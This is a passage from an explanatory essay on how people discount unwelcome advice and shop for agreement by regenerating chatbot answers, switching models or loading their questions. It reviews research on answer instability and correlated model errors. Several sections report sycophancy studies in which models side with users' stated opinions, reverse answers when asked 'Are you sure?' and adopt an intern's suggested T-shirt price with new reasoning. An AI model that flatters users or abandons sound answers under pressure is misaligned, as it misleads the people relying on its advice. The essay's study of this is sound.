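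Pescetelli and Yeung suggest that people use their own confidence as a substitute for feedback. If a participant is 80 per cent sure of an answer and an advisor disagrees, she can infer that the advisor has a 20 per cent chance of being right. If she is guessing, she learns almost nothing about the advisor from the disagreement. This method works well when the advisor's mistakes are independent of hers, for the same reasons that agreement is a sign of accuracy. It goes wrong when she is confident but mistaken, because the advisor who corrects her then loses the most trust. If an advisor warned the company head against her favourite plan, she could be less willing to listen next time, whether or not the warning was right.

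### Why people discount disagreement

Yaniv's explanation is that people know the reasons for their own opinions but not the reasons behind the advice. The student who guessed 1905 remembers how she reached that year, but she knows only that the advisor said 1830. Consistent with this, the more knowledgeable half of the participants in his first experiment gave advice less weight (0.20) than the others did (0.33), since people who know more can think of more support for their own answer.

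Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel (2012) tested the role of a prior opinion by preventing some people from forming one. Participants estimated the calories in foods using other people's estimates, but some didn't know which food the estimates were for. Those participants weighed the estimates more evenly and were more accurate than people who knew the food and could form their own view first. So people can combine others' opinions quite well when they don't have one of their own.

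That result leaves open why having an opinion interferes with taking advice. Another possible explanation is that people treat their own view as evidence about the advisor. Someone fairly sure of 1905 will take 1830 as a sign that the advisor doesn't know much history. Both explanations predict that knowledgeable people will discount advice more, so that finding can't separate them. The distance effect fits the second explanation better. The student knows as little about how an advisor reached 1900 as about how one reached 1830, so lack of access to the reasons doesn't obviously explain why she gives 1830 less weight. Judging the advisor by her own answer would explain it. It would also explain the dots experiment, where trust depended on an advisor's record of agreement and no advisor gave reasons.

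The difference matters for chatbots because they usually explain their answers at length. If people discount advice mainly because they can't see the reasoning behind it, the company head should give a chatbot's "no" more weight than an unexplained "no" from a stranger. If she uses her own view to judge the advisor, she may just dismiss the chatbot's reasons as mistakes because she thinks its conclusion is wrong.

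Another explanation is that caution protects people from bad advice. Cognition and Culture's *Decision-making for a social world* argues that evolution may have favoured some bias towards one's own beliefs because other people can pass on misleading information. A thesis chapter, *Behavioural responses to advice contexts*, adds that participants in these experiments would earn more by taking more advice, but that too much trust can be very harmful outside the laboratory. Laboratory advisors are unusual in having nothing to sell, and participants may still apply the caution they learned from dealing with salesmen.

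None of these explanations requires anyone to want a particular answer. Yaniv argued that motives were largely irrelevant to his results, since participants answered in private, earned money for accuracy and didn't have to defend their first guesses. That seems right, but it also means we can't learn from the experiments what a motive would add, because hardly anyone has a preferred answer to a question like when the Suez Canal opened.

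Ditto and Lopez (1992) varied whether the result of a saliva test was welcome. People who got the unwelcome result waited longer before accepting it and more often tested the strip again. In a further experiment, people with bad news also listed more irregularities in their recent lives, such as poor sleep or an odd diet, that might have spoiled the test. People examined unwelcome results more critically and largely accepted welcome ones.

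Healthy students have some reason to expect good news about their health, though, so part of their extra checking may have come from surprise. That would fit the second explanation, that people judge new evidence by what they already believe. The Bonn experiment with coloured balls separates wanting from expecting more clearly, because its comparison group saw the same probabilities and differed only in having no money at stake. Wanting an answer therefore seems to add to the discounting that occurs even when people don't care about the outcome. The company head knows her own reasons, trusts her own judgement and wants a yes, and all three make her more likely to discount the chatbot's no.

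### When the advice comes from an algorithm

People also discount statistical advice. Yaniv describes an experiment by Lim and O'Connor (1995) in which forecasters gave their own predictions about twice the weight of a statistical forecast. Distrust of machines doesn't seem to be the main cause. Another talk at the symposium where Helmer and colleagues presented reported that people favoured advice from algorithms. People can prefer an algorithm's advice to a human's and still give their own judgment more weight than either.

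Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023), in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, looked for "selective adherence", the tendency to follow algorithmic advice more readily when it matches stereotypes about a group. They ran three experiments in the Netherlands. The first tested only whether people rely too much on algorithms in general, and found no evidence that they do. In the second, 904 participants did follow advice more when it fitted a stereotype, but the effect was about the same whether the advice came from an algorithm or a human expert. The third tested 1,345 civil servants and found no selective adherence.

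That last experiment took place soon after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities had relied on an algorithm with discriminatory results. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the scandal had made civil servants more alert to discrimination. This is plausible and would mean that the habit can be unlearned, but it is only a guess because there is no comparison from before the scandal. Officials may also have behaved better than the public for other reasons. In any case, people may find it harder to set aside a plan of their own than a stereotype about others.

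Bashkirova and Krpan (2024) studied a case closer to the company head's in *Confirmation bias in AI-assisted decision-making*. Psychologists trusted an AI system's recommendations about patient triage more, and accepted them more often, when the recommendations matched their own judgement. The acceptance result needs some care, because a psychologist who ignored the system would still "accept" every recommendation that matched her view. The trust result is harder to dismiss, and it resembles what Pescetelli and Yeung found with dots.

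The weight of advice avoids the problem with acceptance by measuring movement from a first estimate, but it is undefined when the advice equals that estimate, because the formula then divides by zero. This happened in 6.6 per cent of the answers in Schultze, Gerlach and Rittich's airline experiment. To study answers that agree, researchers have to measure confidence or trust instead, which is probably where such an answer has its effect.

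### Little weight and no weight

People who give dissenting advice too little weight can still get most of its benefit. Suppose the principal and the advisor are equally accurate, their errors are independent and neither tends to err in one direction. If she always gives the advice weight *w*, her expected squared error is multiplied by (1 − *w*)² + *w*². This factor is 1 if she ignores the advice and reaches its minimum of 0.5 at a weight of 0.5. At the typical weight of 0.27 it is about 0.61, so she gets nearly four fifths of the possible improvement by moving about a quarter of the way towards the advice.

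Yaniv's data fit this fairly well. Advice reduced the participants' average error from 56 years to 45. Yaniv calculated that if they had given each piece of advice 0.17 more weight, raising the average weight to its best value, the error would have fallen by only about 2 more years, a difference small enough to be chance. Most of the benefit came from giving the other opinion some weight at all.

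People lose that benefit when they replace an unwelcome answer. Suppose the company head thinks her plan has an 80 per cent chance of saving money, and the chatbot's first estimate is 30 per cent. If she discounts that answer as heavily as Yaniv's students did, she lowers her estimate to about 66 per cent. If she instead asks again until she gets 75 per cent and considers only that answer, she lowers it to about 79 per cent. She may well also be more confident than she was before she asked, because the new answer is so close to her own.

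People can also discard dissent when they see all the opinions together. Yaniv and Milyavsky (2007) gave participants several opinions and found that they tended to ignore those furthest from their own and average the rest. They called this egocentric trimming. A principal who trims will end up close to her initial opinion, much like one who regenerates answers, but she and others can still reconsider the rejected opinions.

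Asking for more advice does not necessarily reduce the influence of advice that disagrees, either. In two of Hütter and Ache's experiments, participants could collect as many further opinions as they liked before giving a final estimate. They collected more when the first opinion was far from their own (an average of 8.8 rather than 7.3 in one experiment, and 10.7 rather than 9.8 in the other). They gave the advice more weight when they collected more opinions. Hütter and Ache calculated that weight from the average of all the opinions collected, and participants could not replace an early opinion with a later one.

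The company head can make that swap, but she has read the two refusals, and they may still bother her after she clears them from the screen. The proposal omits the chatbot's first warning, so even a board member who would have moved halfway towards it after reading it gives it a weight of zero.

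## How cheap is another attempt, and how often does it change the answer?

If a human consultant had told the company head no, she would have had to pay a second fee, perhaps wait weeks, and lose some of the first consultant's goodwill to replace that answer. *Seeker beware* (Blunden, Logg and colleagues, 2019) found across nine studies that advisors thought worse of people who ignored their advice, and that experts reacted most strongly.

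The researchers describe several of the studies in an article for general readers, *How Asking Multiple People for Advice Can Backfire* (2019). In five experiments with 1,362 participants, they controlled whether the seeker took the advice. Advisers whose suggestions went unused were more offended, more likely to disparage the seeker and more likely to end the relationship, and they felt less sure of their own abilities. *Why Ignoring Advice Damages Trust at Work*, a Kogod School of Business interview with Blunden, reports that more than half of the financial advisers in one study said they had ended a relationship after a client ignored their advice.

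Asking several people for advice can make them think less of the person asking, even before anyone's advice goes unused. Researchers told 186 experienced workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small tasks, that a novice wanted their advice about using the site. Half believed they were the only advisor, and half believed the novice was also asking four other experts. The second group thought the novice was less likely to follow their advice, rated the novice as less competent and more often chose a different partner for the next task. The novice's part was scripted, so the difference can't be due to less competent novices asking more people.

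Blunden and colleagues trace the problem to a misunderstanding. People who seek advice think they are gathering information, while advisors think they are giving direction and expect the seeker to follow it.

One of the five authors, Francesca Gino, has been accused of falsifying data in other papers, which she denies. In Many Co-Authors' *Living #33*, the other four state that she did not help collect the data for any of the studies listed there.

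These penalties may not deter many people. Among 119 employees who had sought advice in the past month, 58 per cent had consulted more than one advisor and 53 per cent had ignored a recommendation. But loyalty seems to hold some people back. In the experiments in *Are consumers too trusting?*, people recognised when a second opinion could help them but were more reluctant to get one if they had an ongoing relationship with an expert. This reluctance limits honest second opinions as much as shopping for agreement.

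Asking a chatbot again offends no one and adds no consulting fee. For someone who only wants a yes, another attempt is worth making whenever the chance of a yes, multiplied by its value to her, exceeds the cost of trying. Suppose a second consultant charges $5,000 and has a one in ten chance of approving a company head's plan. The yes would have to be worth more than $50,000 to her to justify the fee. Regenerating a chatbot's answer and checking whether it says yes takes half a minute at most, though reading a page of advice properly takes longer. At $100 an hour, half a minute of her time costs about 83 cents, so even if a new answer had only a one in a hundred chance of being favourable, a yes worth $84 would justify another attempt.

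A consultant would also remember the first conversation, and if she asked him the same question again a few days later, he would want to know what had changed. A new chat normally contains nothing from the earlier one, and when she regenerates an answer in the same chat, the software typically starts again from her question and leaves out the answer she rejected. Some chatbots have a memory feature that carries information between conversations, which might bring the earlier warning into the new chat but might just as easily bring in her enthusiasm for the plan.

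### What temperature does

How much she gains from these cheap attempts depends on how much the answers vary. Developers control part of that variation with a setting called temperature. The probabilities for the next token start out as scores from the model, which the software converts with the formula

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T),

where z_i is the score of token i, T is the temperature, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary.

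In the invented example from the start, "risky" was four times as likely as "sensible" to be the next word. If that is the ratio at a temperature of 1, lowering the temperature to 0.5 squares the ratio, making "risky" 16 times as likely. Raising the temperature to 2 takes the square root, making "risky" only twice as likely. As the temperature approaches 0, the software picks the top-scoring token every time. Many systems also use top-p sampling, which discards unlikely tokens before the draw. A top-p of 0.9 keeps only the most likely tokens that together account for 90 per cent of the probability. Programmers can often adjust these settings, but people using an ordinary chatbot usually can't.

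Temperature changes the odds of each token, but its effect on the model's conclusion is much harder to predict. A model may word its advice differently every time and still always conclude that the user's plan is a bad idea, or it may be so evenly split between two conclusions that its answer changes from one run to the next.

In *AI Financial Advice* (2026), a model wrote financial advice and a second step converted the text into numbers, such as how much to spend and what share of savings to hold in stocks. The researchers ran the same request through both steps five times, and also measured the variation from repeating only the second step. Repeating only the second step typically produced about a tenth as much variation in spending, and a quarter as much in stocks, as repeating both steps did. Most of the variation therefore arose when the model wrote the advice afresh.

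Even a temperature of 0 doesn't guarantee identical answers. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025) offer several possible reasons in *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, but they can't confirm them because the models are proprietary. Computers round after each step of a calculation, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. The order may change when a company splits the work between processors, and different servers may round differently. If two tokens are almost equally likely, a tiny difference can change which one the model picks, and everything after it may change too.

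### Ten answers to the same question

Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce (2026), in *The Judgment-Consequence Gap*, put moral questions to 12 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. Seven of the models ran both with and without extended reasoning, making 19 configurations. The questions were about two patients who needed the same kidney, one of whom had a harmful habit such as smoking or heavy drinking. The models rated, for example, how responsible that patient was for the illness. Each configuration answered every question ten times in separate sessions, at a temperature of 1.

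The researchers recorded how often each configuration gave its most common answer. The median share across configurations was between 63 and 84 per cent, depending on the question. If ten answers were chosen at random, the most common one would average about 38 per cent of them on a five-point scale and 32 per cent on a seven-point scale. The paper uses lower chance levels, 20 and 14 per cent, but in a small random sample some option will usually be ahead by luck. The models were therefore fairly consistent, but a second attempt at a typical question could well produce a different rating.

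A chatbot's rating can change without changing its verdict. Suppose it rates the company head's plan ten times, on a scale from "definitely no" to "definitely yes", and gives seven answers of "no", two of "definitely no" and one of "neutral". The most common answer makes up only 70 per cent of the ten, but none of them is a yes. In *Benchmarking In-context Experiential Learning Through Repeated Product Recommendations* (2025), GPT-4o simulated shoppers and answered each of 109 questions ten times. Another model classified 94.4 per cent of the answers as matching the majority position. Most of the others differed only in detail, such as a budget of "under $50" instead of "$30 to $50".

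Hosseini and colleagues also asked for a decision, which is closer to a yes or a no. The kidney could go to the patient without the harmful habit, to the other patient, or to one of them at random. Most configurations chose the random draw nearly every time, so regenerating the answer would rarely have changed it. But in the earlier study that supplied the questions, 67.6 per cent of people gave the kidney to the patient without the habit, so a consistent answer was not necessarily one that people would agree with.

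Voting advice varies more. In *Hi Gemini, Who Should I Vote For?* (2026), researchers had Google's Gemini recommend a party twice to each of 6,022 survey respondents. The two recommendations matched in 85 per cent of cases, so roughly 900 people would have got a different party by asking again. The overall distribution of recommendations barely changed because the individual changes largely cancelled out. This reassured the researchers, who wanted to know which parties Gemini favoured, but a person asking for herself could still keep whichever answer she preferred.

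Numerical recommendations can be steadier. *Same Person, Different Advice* (2026) describes an audit in which models recommended how much of a household's money to put into stocks. Repeating the same request moved the recommended share by an average of only 0.6 to 4.2 percentage points, depending on the model. Changing the household's answer to a question about risk tolerance moved it by 24 to 35 points. Someone hoping for riskier advice could therefore have changed the recommendation much more by describing herself differently than by asking again. Other changes to the question may also have a larger effect than repeating it.

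### When the answer is one side or the other

Blair-Stanek and Van Durme ran the best test of repeated verdicts, using 500 cases from American federal appeals courts in which the three judges had split two to one. OpenAI's o1 model summarised the facts and the strongest arguments for each side, and changed the names so that other models would be less likely to recognise the cases. The researchers then asked three models which party should win, putting each question to each model 20 times at a temperature of 0.

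Claude 3.5 gave at least one answer on each side in 10.6 per cent of the cases, GPT-4o in 43.0 per cent and Gemini 1.5 in 50.4 per cent. For GPT-4o and Gemini, nearly all of the 20 answers agreed in a disproportionate number of these cases. The researchers also tested o1 on 50 of the cases, at its fixed temperature of 1, and its answers changed sides on 14 of them. Its answers were probably more consistent than GPT-4o's despite the higher temperature, perhaps because it reasoned longer before answering.

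These cases were hard by design, so the figures probably overstate how often a model would reverse itself on an easier question. Even so, GPT-4o took the same side all 20 times in more than half of the cases. The temperature of 0 would tend to make the figures understate reversals, since answers from the chatbots most people use vary more randomly. The models are also old by 2026 standards, and newer ones may be more consistent. A similar test with current models and plans like the company head's would be more informative, but there doesn't seem to be one.

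A legal expert then read pairs of answers in which the same model had favoured opposite parties, and found none of the legal analysis unsound. One case depended on whether a restriction on commercial speech went further than necessary. The models reached opposite conclusions on this question in different answers, and upheld or struck down the restriction accordingly. A reader who saw only one of these answers could not have known that the next run might favour the other party. Likewise, the company head's board could examine the reasoning in the third answer closely and find nothing wrong with it, even though the first two answers may have been just as well argued.

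Regeneration is most likely to change the verdict when the model is about equally likely to give either one. The fairest summary of its answers would then be that the question is finely balanced, which a confident page in favour of the plan does not convey.

The company head may not need a complete reversal. In *The Impact of Revealing Large Language Model Stochasticity on Trust* (2025), four participants saw several AI answers to a question about work-life balance. They noticed that the main message, to set boundaries, stayed much the same, but some of the specific suggestions seemed to conflict. If her chatbot advises against full automation every time but only sometimes adds that a short trial would be reasonable, she could build her proposal around the trial, even though a researcher counting verdicts would record no change in the answer.

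### Does another model give another answer?

On the legal questions, switching models changed the verdict more often than regenerating did, at least for Claude. Pairs of models agreed on 70 to 79 per cent of answers, so switching changed the verdict 21 to 30 per cent of the time. Claude's answers varied in only 10.6 per cent of cases, so even if they were evenly split in all of those, two of its answers to the same question would have disagreed at most about 6 per cent of the time. The cases that produced mixed answers also differed between models, with only 24 of the 500 doing so for all three, so a principal who couldn't change one model's verdict by regenerating might have been able to change another's.

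In the kidney decision, a more extreme example, Meta's Llama 4 Scout almost always gave the kidney to the patient without the harmful habit and never chose at random, while some other models favoured a random draw. Regenerating would rarely have changed the answer from either, but switching between them would have changed it immediately.

Still, models resemble each other more than their number suggests. They agreed with each other on the legal cases much more than they agreed with the courts, whose decisions they matched only 46 to 54 per cent of the time. Because accurate models also tend to agree with each other, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measures how often two models choose the same answer when both are wrong. On one set of multiple-choice questions, answered by 71 models, each question had three wrong options, so two models choosing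 among them at random would agree a third of the time. They agreed 60 per cent of the time. On another set, with 349 models and usually more options, they agreed 42 per cent of the time, compared with about 13 per cent for random choices.

Models from the same company or with the same underlying design shared more of their errors. More accurate models also shared more errors with each other, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. Someone who consults the best model from each company is therefore likely to get less independent opinions than they hoped.

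Majority voting doesn't reliably solve the problem. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a multiple-choice question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of the questions, compared with 90.5 per cent for the best single model. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4 per cent of the questions, but the others often outvoted it. So an answer that only one model gives may be correct, although the vote itself doesn't show when it is.

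*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions. It gives a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. Averaging three forecasts whose errors are equally large and correlate at 0.77 reduces random error about as much as averaging 1.2 independent forecasts (3 / (1 + 2 × 0.77)). At a correlation of 0.2, the equivalent is 2.1.

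Some of this correlation may arise even when the forecasts are good. If two forecasters both say there is a 70 per cent chance of rain, they will both be 30 points too low when it rains and 70 points too high when it doesn't, even if 70 per cent was the best possible forecast. The human range also comes from earlier research, which may have used easier or harder questions. The models are probably less independent than people, but how much less is uncertain.

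### Similar words and similar verdicts

Advice is more open-ended than a forecast or an exam question. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, collected responses to 100 open-ended requests, such as writing a metaphor about time. They converted each response into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its content, and measured how similar the embeddings were, with 1 meaning that two embeddings point in the same direction. The average similarity between two different models' responses ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. When asked for a social media motto about success and wealth, two Qwen models produced exactly the same one. When one model answered the same request 50 times, the average similarity among its responses was above 0.8 in 79 per cent of cases.

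Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, argue that these scores are hard to interpret. Two responses to the same request will share a topic, a format and much of their vocabulary, even when their ideas differ. They compared pairs of responses that answered the same request with different ideas, and 20 to 32 per cent still scored above 0.8. Pairs in the original study exceeded that score two to three times as often, so some similarity remains unexplained. It is unclear how much of it is specific to AI, because neither study measured how similar people's responses would be.

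For the company head, the criticism matters more than the original finding. A page supporting her plan and a page opposing it might score as very similar because both would discuss her managers, the vendor and the cost of going back. Similar text is weak evidence that models will give the same verdict. The legal cases are better evidence because they allow a direct comparison of verdicts, and the models disagreed on them often enough to make switching worthwhile.

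### Hard to escape, easy to mistake for confirmation

Similarity between models can make shopping for agreement harder. If the first chatbot advises against the plan because of a risk that most models treat as serious, the next one will probably advise against it too. Kim and colleagues simulated a comparable problem for job applicants, using models to rate how well résumés fitted job descriptions. Each of 20 firms interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If the firms had ranked applicants at random, about 0.3 per cent of applicants would have received no interviews. When each firm used a randomly chosen model, about 20 per cent received none. Some of those applicants were presumably a poor fit, so shared errors don't account for the whole difference. But an applicant whom one model rejected could not count on an independent judgement from the next, and neither could the company head if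 models generally advised against her plan.

The same similarity makes a favourable set of answers look stronger than it is. Suppose three companies' chatbots all approve the plan, and she tells the board so. The board may take this as three independent opinions, but the models could all make the same mistake about how well such systems work, or all tend to agree with her. Kim and colleagues measured shared errors on exam questions and résumés, and did not test whether models side with the user in the same cases, so the second possibility is an inference, though a reasonable one given how readily models affirm users who ask for advice. If her question made it obvious that she wanted a yes, all three chatbots had the same hint. A consultant might have noticed the hint too, but she could have chosen one who disliked automation.

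## How does rewording the question bring agreement?

If the company head's question already contains the answer, she can get agreement without finding a friendly consultant or trying the same chatbot a third time. She may not notice that she has worded it this way. Here are four ways she could ask about her plan.

| Version | Wording | What the chatbot must do to warn her |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | "Should we let an AI system make all our hiring and purchasing decisions?" | Answer no |
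| Opinion | "I think we should let an AI system make all these decisions. Do you agree?" | Contradict her |
| Benefits | "What would we gain by letting an AI system make all these decisions?" | Add something she didn't ask for |
| How-to | "How should we introduce an AI system to make all these decisions?" | Question a decision she seems to have made |

The neutral question and the opinion question both allow any answer, including "it depends". But answering no to the opinion question means contradicting her, and sycophancy makes the AI less likely to do that.

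The benefits and how-to questions can bring apparent agreement without any sycophancy. An advisor who thought the plan was a mistake could still honestly list its real benefits or write a sound timetable for it, and the board would probably read either one as support. A good advisor would mention the drawbacks anyway, but the warning would be an aside in an answer about something else, and she could cut it without changing the rest.

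*Single LLM Debate, MoLaCE* (2025) gives a simpler example of a question with a built-in assumption: "Why is it harmful to eat watermelon seeds?" The seeds pass through the digestive system, so a model that accepts the question has to invent a harm. The company head can't look up whether her plan is a good idea, as she could with a claim about watermelon seeds.

If she asks the how-to question first, she hasn't strictly shopped for agreement, because she asked only once, and counting her attempts wouldn't reveal a problem. But the board still gets a favourable page from an advisor that never had to judge the plan.

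Researchers have mostly studied the effect of stating an opinion. *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (2026) cites Dubois and colleagues, who found that models were more sycophantic when users made a statement than when they asked a question, and even more so when the statement expressed conviction. *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) reports that Wang and colleagues (2025) found users' opinions could override a model's learned knowledge, whether or not the users claimed expertise. First-person opinions had a larger effect than third-person ones. But leading phrases can also backfire. *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* also cites Braun, who reworded classification questions so that models had to agree or disagree, and found that they tended to answer no. The company head can't rely on any particular phrase, but each attempt takes only half a minute, so she can try several.

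### Advice seekers who supply the answer

People also put their own views into requests to other people. Reif, Larrick and Soll (2024), in *The inclusion of anchors when seeking advice*, found that people asking an advisor for a number included some of their own thinking about it 20 to 50 per cent of the time. The journal's summary, OBHDP (2024), gives the example of someone asking how long a project will take and adding, "Do you think 8 weeks is enough time?" The 8 weeks is an anchor, a figure that pulls the advisor's estimate towards it.

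In five preregistered studies with 6,981 participants, Reif and colleagues found that people included anchors more often when they wanted to seem capable and hardworking, and that advisors thought better of them for it. People who were trying not to influence the advisor included fewer. But anchors also made the advisors' errors more like the seekers' own and the final decisions less accurate.

Suppose the company head thinks installing the system will take 8 weeks, but it will really take 16. An advisor who hasn't heard her figure says 20, and their average is 14. If he hears her figure and moves halfway towards it, he says 14 and the average drops to 11. She also sees a gap of 6 weeks between their estimates instead of 12, so she has less reason to doubt her own.

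The loss is larger if she then gives his advice only the typical weight of 0.27. With an independent and equally accurate advisor, that weight cuts her expected squared error by about 39 per cent. If he has already moved halfway towards her, his own judgement gets half that weight, and her error falls by about 23 per cent.

*What's Accessible Is Expressible* (Reif, Larrick and Soll, 2025) reports two preregistered studies with 2,109 participants, in which people who engaged more deeply with a decision before asking for advice were more likely to anchor their advisor. Reif and colleagues attribute this to people's own views coming to mind more easily when they write the request after thinking about the decision. Someone who has worked on a delegation plan for months may therefore write her conclusion into the question without meaning to steer anyone. She can still think the question through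 beforehand, so that she has a view of her own to compare with the advice, but she has to keep her conclusion out of the request.

Few people need to impress a chatbot, so that cause may be weaker, but having one's own view in mind should matter as much as it does with a person.

### A narrow question gets a narrow answer

*The narrow search effect and how broadening search promotes belief updating* (Leung and Urminsky, 2025) reports 21 studies with 9,906 participants. In one, 768 people rated their beliefs about topics such as the health effects of caffeine and wrote Google search terms to learn more. Most of the terms were neutral, but between 9 and 34 per cent, depending on the topic, leaned one way. The direction of the terms correlated weakly but consistently with people's existing beliefs (0.13 to 0.24).

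The correlation was 0.34 in another study, in which 713 people each chose a food or drink whose health effects they were unsure about. Only 8 per cent said they had worded the search to confirm what they believed, and leaving them out barely changed the result. Some of the others may not have known or admitted their motives. Still, loaded questions seem common among people who think they are just looking for information.

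Leung and Urminsky randomly assigned people to search Google for opposite phrases, such as "nuclear energy is good" and "nuclear energy is bad". On all six topics, people's beliefs afterwards differed in the direction of the phrase they had searched, by 0.29 to 1.39 standard deviations. When 251 other people saw identical results under different search terms, their beliefs did not differ detectably, so the effect came from the results each phrase brought up.

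Another 774 people read answers that ChatGPT 3.5 had given to opposite queries. Their beliefs about gas prices, crime rates and nuclear energy differed by about half a standard deviation depending on which answers they read, even though the answers acknowledged the other side. The gap was much smaller than with Google for nuclear energy and larger for crime rates, so this old model was not clearly better or worse than a search engine. The result suggests that a sentence or two about the drawbacks, at the end of a page of benefits, would not give the company head a balanced view.

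The wording can also affect what people do. Among 346 students in the Netherlands, 52 per cent of those who had to search for caffeine's benefits chose a caffeinated energy drink to take home, compared with 36 per cent of those who had to search for its risks.

In a study of 130 people, searching a second time did not weaken the link between their initial and final beliefs, although a sample that small could miss a modest effect. Prompting users worked better. Before 431 people searched for either the benefits or the risks of caffeine, the researchers asked half of them to consider how their beliefs might have differed with the opposite search term. This roughly halved the gap between those who searched for benefits and those who searched for risks, from 1.67 points to 0.87. Leung and Urminsky call such prompts limited, and a clear gap did remain, but halving it is a good result for a single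 question.

They were more hopeful about changing the answers. In one study, 770 people looked up how age affects thinking, using a search engine that secretly showed some of them results for their own search term and others a mix of positive and negative results. In another, 793 people asked a chatbot a question on the same topic. The chatbot had hidden instructions to give either the most relevant and accurate answer or a balanced one with several perspectives, both in about 250 words. In each study, people who got the broader answer viewed ageing about 0.6 points more positively than the others did, and found the answer just as useful and relevant.

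A more positive view may not be more accurate, since Leung and Urminsky measured whether people's beliefs moved but did not test whether they moved towards the truth. They also point out that broader results can expose some people to more misinformation. But a broader default reaches people who don't realise that their question is narrow. If a chatbot answered the company head's question about benefits with the costs as well, she would at least see the costs. She might not act on them, because Leung and Urminsky expect the remedy to work when beliefs are open to change. She could also tell the chatbot to leave the costs out.

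### Questions in a conversation

People may ask more loaded questions when they talk to a chatbot than when they use a search engine. The main evidence is an early experiment, *Generative Echo Chamber?* (Sharma, Liao and Xiao, 2024), in which 115 people researched a controversial topic such as universal health care. Some used an ordinary search tool, and others used a GPT-4 chatbot that drew on the same 47 documents. For each person, the researchers subtracted the percentage of queries that went against the person's existing view from the percentage that fitted it. The average difference was 1.5 percentage points with the search tool, 15.0 with the chatbot, and 16.2 with a version that linked to its sources.

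The loaded questions had limited effects. Chatbot users' opinions did not shift further towards their original side, and their essays were no more one-sided, perhaps because the chatbot was instructed to stay neutral. But when they read two new articles afterwards, they favoured the one on their side more strongly than search users did.

In a second experiment, Sharma and colleagues made the chatbot favour the user's view, and the average score rose to 42.9 points, from 15.6 with the neutral version. Users did not rate the agreeable chatbot as significantly more biased than the neutral one. A chatbot that opposed the user's view hardly changed the average (12.3). People typically made only three or four queries, so one question could change a person's score a lot, but the rise with the agreeable chatbot was large. If agreement leads to more one-sided questions, the company head could start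 with the opinion question, get a friendly answer and ask the how-to question a few minutes later.

There is little newer evidence about how people word such questions. *Confirming Our Biases?* (2026) calls the extent of users' confirmation bias with language models "largely unexplored". Baek, Lee and Shin (2026), in *How You Ask Shapes What You Get*, analysed 16,447 real requests for advice but did not check whether they favoured one answer. In the largest collection, about one request in six was long but contained little useful information. Models tended to give these requests shorter, vaguer answers and did not ask what the user meant. The study can't show that the wording caused this, but it suggests the company head shouldn't rely on a chatbot to ask about what she leaves out.

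A stated opinion can also affect the research a model does for the user. *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* (2026) tested models that search for documents and choose which ones to open. Before the search, the researchers planted a hypothesis that added no evidence. Wrong hypotheses reduced accuracy by as much as 43.5 percentage points, with large differences between models, while correct ones from a user generally improved it. So an opinion in the question does most harm when the person is wrong and most needs the advice. The experiment can't show whether the models were being sycophantic or trusting a user who might have known something.

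### Before the first answer or after it

The company head could also ask the neutral question, get a no, and only then mention her preference. In *Confirmation Bias in LLM Pricing Recommendations*, Cohen and Hage-Youssef compared a suggestion made before a model's first answer with one made after it. Both are at McGill University, but the paper also comes from the consultancy CRA, which posted it in July 2026 and describes Cohen as its own. They have submitted it to the journal *Management Science*, and their data and prompts are public.

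The researchers asked Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini to price a premium T-shirt, and supplied details such as its $12 cost and competitors' prices. Without a suggested price, Claude's median recommendation was $65 and GPT-5.4 Mini's was $58. In some runs, they added a sentence to the request saying that an intern, a manager, McKinsey or some other source had suggested a particular price. In others, they let the model answer first, then asked whether it was sure and mentioned the suggested price. If it didn't adopt that price, they pressed it up to four more times.

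The table shows how often the models recommended exactly the suggested price.

| Model and suggested price | Suggestion before first answer | After one challenge | After up to five challenges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5, $52 | 23% | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, $78 | 15% | 98% | 100% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, $100 | 0% | 64% | 99% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, $160 | 0% | 13% | 83% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini, $47 | 5% | 26% | 69% |
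| GPT-5.4 Mini, $70 | 7% | 32% | 68% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini, $90 | 1% | 1% | 11% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini, $160 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Claude accepted the suggested price far more often when the suggestion came after it had answered, and the source of the suggestion no longer mattered much. When the suggestion of $52 came first, attributing it to McKinsey lowered Claude's average price by about $8, while attributing it to an intern lowered the average by less than $3. When challenged after answering, Claude adopted the intern's $52 in 99 per cent of cases.

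The explanations changed along with the prices. In one conversation, Claude recommended $48 and described the shirt as a competitive basic. When the researchers replied that an intern had suggested $160, it recommended $160 and argued that the shirt belonged among luxury products. Someone who read only the final answer would see reasons for charging $160 but wouldn't learn that an intern had suggested that price.

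GPT-5.4 Mini's results are harder to interpret because its recommendations were often close to the suggested price without matching it. When the suggestion of $70 came first, 85 per cent of its recommendations were within $2 of that price. The paper's figures imply that only about 69 per cent were that close after up to five challenges. The early suggestion therefore seems to have had more influence at $70, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's conclusion that both models move more when the suggestion comes later.

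The experiment also can't separate the effect of timing from that of pressure, because only the later suggestion came with "Are you sure?" That question may have some effect by itself. *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy* describes research by Laban and colleagues (2024) in which the question could make models reverse correct answers. Asking it might feel like a responsible check to the company head.

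Both models are small and cheap, so more capable ones may be harder to persuade. But a low price can make agreement obviously wrong, and a delegation plan rarely includes a number that offers the same protection. Claude eventually accepted $160 in 83 per cent of conversations but $10 in only 13 per cent, presumably because $10 was below the cost of the shirt.

### One option or several

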